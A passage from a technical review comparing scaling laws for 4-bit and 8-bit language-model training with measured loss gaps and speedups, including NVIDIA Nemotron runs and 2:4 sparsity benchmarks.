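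The team also found that 7 percent of the parameters had gradients of exactly zero by the end of training, a side effect that loss curves don't show. In a test with a smaller model, NVFP4 training produced about three times as many zero gradients as BF16 after 1 trillion tokens, and switching back to BF16 returned the number to normal. The BF16 version reached a similar number after about 10 trillion tokens, with the same pattern of shrinking channels in its weights. Rounding may therefore speed up a process that also happens in 16 bits. If the affected channels contribute little, the model loses some effective size as training continues, which a constant ρ_N would not capture.

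*Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) covers a larger model, with 550 billion total and 55 billion active parameters, trained on 20 trillion tokens. Because a complete BF16 run for comparison would have taken a great deal of compute, the team copied the model at three points during training, continued each copy in BF16 for 74 billion tokens, and compared its loss with that of the main run.

| Tokens at the switch | Gap over the first 5 billion tokens | Gap over the last 5 billion tokens |
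|---|---|---|
| 5 trillion | 0.27% | 0.33% |
| 10 trillion | 0.28% | 0.34% |
| 16 trillion | 0.25% | 0.03% |

At 16 trillion tokens the main run had begun to diverge, and the BF16 copy diverged with it, so the last figure does not show that the gap closed. The team found no definite cause. Switching to BF16 did not fix the problem, which suggests that rounding in the later steps was not responsible, though earlier 4-bit training could have contributed. The team fixed it by restarting from 15 trillion tokens and lowering the learning rate immediately, and shortened the planned run to 20 trillion tokens.

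An earlier divergence, at about 8 trillion tokens, did come from low precision, but the cause was BF16 rather than NVFP4. To save time, the team had started adding up the output layer's gradients in BF16 instead of 32 bits, and rounding erased small contributions from two auxiliary prediction layers. Going back to 32 bits solved the problem.

The gaps in the table are probably smaller than the full difference from a BF16 model. They include only the part of that difference that 74 billion tokens of BF16 training can recover. All three copies also split off before the learning rate fell, which is when the gap widened in the 12-billion-parameter model.

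### Observed gaps and predicted gaps

The 12-billion-parameter run is the best large-scale test of the fitted laws because it has a complete baseline. The table shows the gap each law implies for a model of this size trained on 10 trillion tokens. The calculation treats the FP8 baseline as lossless, uses the corrected Chinchilla constants where a law has only a multiplier for model size, and assumes every layer runs in 4 bits.

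| Law | Form of the damage | Predicted gap in loss |
|---|---|---|
| Frantar, Evci and colleagues | Constant multiplier of 0.747 | 0.016 |
| Chen and colleagues | Grows slowly with data | 0.027 |
| Kim and colleagues | Multiplier and persistent error | 0.027 |
| Sun and colleagues | Grows quickly with data | 0.12 |

If the model's final loss was between 1 and 2, the observed gap of 1.5 percent is between 0.015 and 0.03. The first three predictions (a multiplier, slow growth and a floor) are compatible with that range, so this run doesn't rule out any of them. Sun and colleagues' prediction is four to eight times too high, even though they rounded fewer tensors than NVIDIA did. Their law also predicts that such a model's loss should rise after a critical data size of roughly 1 trillion tokens, but the NVFP4 loss stayed within 1 percent of the FP8 loss for 8 trillion tokens.

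The copies of Nemotron 3 Ultra provide a second test of how the penalty from 4-bit training grows with data. Sun and colleagues' law predicts that the penalty grows by 43 percent between 5 and 10 trillion tokens, and Chen and colleagues' law predicts 5 percent. The measured penalty went from 0.33 to 0.34 percent. It therefore seems to grow very slowly with data, or not at all, while the learning rate is constant.

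Other NVFP4 runs have smaller loss gaps than the floor of 0.0227 implied by the sum of Kim and colleagues' persistent errors. In *Dissecting Outlier Dynamics in LLM NVFP4 Pretraining*, the best recipe brought a 1.3-billion-parameter model to a loss of 2.181, which is 0.013 above BF16. That recipe kept the last four blocks in BF16, but even if this removed a fifth of the error, the floor would still be 0.018. The Nemotron 3 Ultra gap of 0.34 percent is less than 0.007 for any loss below 2. The persistent error therefore depends on the recipe, on which layers stay in higher precision, and possibly on the size of the model, rather than being fixed for NVFP4.

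### The 2024 forecast

When Kumar and colleagues published their precision laws in November 2024, some researchers saw them as a sign that scaling was ending. Tim Dettmers, who co-wrote *The case for 4-bit precision*, called the work "the most important paper in a long time", according to the news site The Decoder. He thought it showed that the field had reached the limits of quantization, which, together with the physical limits of chips, made a "perfect storm" for the end of scaling. In his view, efficient methods such as 8-bit training were running out, and few options remained besides larger data centers, specialized models and distillation, in which a small model learns from a large one.

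Within a year, NVIDIA had trained a model in 4 bits on 10 trillion tokens, and by mid-2026 it had also trained a 550-billion-parameter model in 4 bits. The optimum of 7 to 8 bits in Kumar and colleagues' law depended on coarse activation scales, and block-scaled formats removed much of that limitation.

The forecast was more accurate about precisions below 4 bits. Current chips do arithmetic no faster below 4 bits than at 4 bits, and the measured multipliers fall steeply at 2 bits. Moving from 8 to 4 bits has also saved less in practice than the rated speeds suggest.

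### Why half the bits is less than twice the speed

Lower precision speeds up only the matrix multiplications. Attention scores, normalization, optimizer updates and communication between chips usually take as long as before. If the multiplications take up a share f of a BF16 training step and run s_k times faster in the new format, the whole step speeds up by s, where

1/s = (1 − f) + f/s_k.

*LoongForge-Embodied* (2026) measured both quantities for a robot-control model. Individual multiplications ran 1.8 to 2.0 times as fast in FP8 as in BF16, but training throughput rose by only 13 percent. This matches the formula if only a quarter of the training step became faster.

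Rounding also takes time. For every tensor, the chip must find the largest values, compute scales, round the numbers and pack them into the layout that the next multiplication needs. The forward and backward passes need different layouts. If separate programs do this work, each one reads the 16-bit numbers from memory and writes its result back, which can use up the time saved by lower precision.

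NVFP4 adds another delay because its 32-bit scale depends on the largest value in the whole tensor, so the chip must examine every block before it can finish any of them. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining*, by Robert Hu, reduces these delays by combining the rounding with the operation that produces the numbers. One version replaces the tensor-wide scale with scales for smaller tiles, so each part of the chip can continue without waiting for the others.

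The next table shows measured speedups for complete training steps. Two entries are special cases. *End-to-End MXFP8 Reinforcement Learning on Blackwell* covers reinforcement learning, in which the model also spends time generating text. *Hardware-Aware FP4 FlashAttention-4* (2026) combines NVFP4 linear layers with some 8-bit attention arithmetic, and its quantized run ended at a loss of 2.361, versus 2.310 in BF16.

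| Source | Model or task | Format | Speed relative to BF16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fishman and colleagues | Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | FP8 | 1.34 |
| *μnit Scaling* | 1 to 13 billion parameters | FP8 | 1.25–1.33 |
| *Apertus* | 8 billion parameters | FP8 | 1.26 |
| *LoongForge-Embodied* | Robot control | FP8 | 1.13 |
| *End-to-End MXFP8 Reinforcement Learning on Blackwell* | Reinforcement learning | MXFP8 | 1.12 |
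| *Hardware-Aware FP4 FlashAttention-4* | Pretraining | NVFP4 and FP8 | 1.11 |
| *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* | Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | NVFP4, standard software | 1.47 |
| *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* | Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | 4 bits, fastest custom software | 2.02 |

The systems used different chips and models, so small differences between rows mean little. But all the 8-bit results are far below the rated speedup of 2, and the 4-bit results are far below 4. Software accounts for much of the shortfall, since Hu's fastest version processed 37 percent more tokens per second than the standard NVFP4 software on the same hardware.

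### The product with measured speeds

Frantar and colleagues' 4-bit multiplier (ρ_N) of 0.747 gives a product s·ρ_N of 3.0 with an ideal speedup (s) of 4. With the speedup of 1.47 measured on standard software, the product is 1.10, so a 4-bit run would match a BF16 run with 10 percent more compute, rather than one with three times the compute. With the fastest custom software, the product is 1.5. For 8 bits, their multiplier of 0.857 and a measured speedup of 1.3 give a product of 1.11, compared with 1.7 with the ideal speedup. The large advantage of 4 bits over 8 therefore disappears with standard software.

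These products combine a multiplier from one set-up with a speed from another. Hu measured both speed and loss for the same 8-billion-parameter model trained on 160 billion tokens, which allows a more direct check. A faster run could process more tokens in the same time, and the corrected Chinchilla constants give the resulting reduction in loss. The table assumes a BF16 loss of 2.

| Recipe | Speedup | Measured loss gap | Gap in loss | Reduction from the additional tokens |
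|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVFP4, last four blocks in BF16 | 1.44 | 0.87% | 0.017 | 0.021 |
| NVFP4 in all blocks | 1.47 | 1.34% | 0.027 | 0.022 |
| MXFP4 with custom software | 1.98 | 2.11% | 0.042 | 0.037 |

Only the first recipe has a net benefit, and it is small. Using the saved time for a larger model would help about as much as using it for more tokens, because 20 tokens per parameter is near the optimum. Each recipe had one run, and the learning rate never fell, so the differences between 0.017 and 0.021 and between 0.042 and 0.037 are too small to establish whether 4-bit training is better overall. The results do show that the benefit of the saved time roughly offsets the loss in quality, even when the entire run stays in 4 bits.

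Switching back to BF16 for the last 18 percent of the run would improve the result considerably. The first recipe's overall speedup would fall from 1.44 to 1.33, but the additional tokens would lower the loss by 0.017, with little or no loss gap from lower precision to offset this. For the MXFP4 recipe, the speedup would fall from 1.98 to 1.68 and the loss reduction would be 0.029. Both loss reductions assume that the switch closes the gap as completely as it did in NVIDIA's 12-billion-parameter model.

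### Measured speed of sparse models

*Accelerating Sparse Deep Neural Networks* (2021) describes how NVIDIA's chips store only the nonzero values of a matrix with the 2:4 pattern, along with a short code for their positions. The chip uses the code to select the matching inputs and does half as many multiplications. The speedup approaches a factor of two only when the matrices are large.

Newer chips have the same limitation. *SpenseGPT* (2026) found that 2:4 sparse multiplications for a 32-billion-parameter model on NVIDIA's B200 ran up to twice as fast as dense ones when the chip processed many tokens at once. With few tokens, the gain was small, and the sparse version was sometimes slower. Pretraining uses large batches, so it is better suited to 2:4 sparsity than a chatbot serving one user.

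For years, research on 2:4 training only simulated the speedup. *Accelerating Transformer Pre-training with 2:4 Sparsity* (2024) describes itself as the first report of an end-to-end speedup in transformer pretraining with this pattern. It also found that a dense phase improves quality more at the end of training than at the beginning, which is an assumption behind Madhyastha and colleagues' later recipe.

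In *Is 2:4 Sparsity Still Worth It?*, Qin (2026) measured how much 2:4 sparsity speeds up finished models on three generations of GPUs. Linear layers ran 1.3 to 1.7 times as fast, and a complete model in FP8 on an H100 processed prompts 27 percent faster. Estimates of ρ_N for 2:4 sparsity in earlier sections range from just under 0.5 to 0.78, so multiplying ρ_N by a speedup of 1.27 gives at most 0.99. If training speeds up no more than prompt processing does, 2:4 sparsity therefore only breaks even at the highest estimate of ρ_N.

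Qin also compared adding 2:4 sparsity with moving to the next lower precision. As long as the hardware supported a lower precision, sparsity was worse in both accuracy and speed, because it removes the same fraction of the weights at any precision, while rounding from 16 bits to 8 does very little damage. Sparsity becomes useful only at the lowest supported precision, and the model then needs retraining, which restored perplexity long before it restored reasoning. In FP4, NVIDIA's Blackwell chips require a stricter pattern in which zeros come in pairs, and the retraining within Qin's budget did not recover the quality lost to it.

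Unstructured sparsity seldom speeds up a GPU. The fast matrix circuits need a fixed number of multiplications per group, and freely placed zeros leave some groups full and others empty. The chip can either multiply the zeros, which saves no time, or skip them on its general-purpose circuits, which are several times slower. If those circuits are 8 times slower, at least 87.5 percent of the weights have to be zero to break even, before counting the time needed to look up the positions of the nonzero weights. In the T5 sweeps, gradual pruning to that level was a disadvantage even on hypothetical hardware that skips every zero with no overhead.
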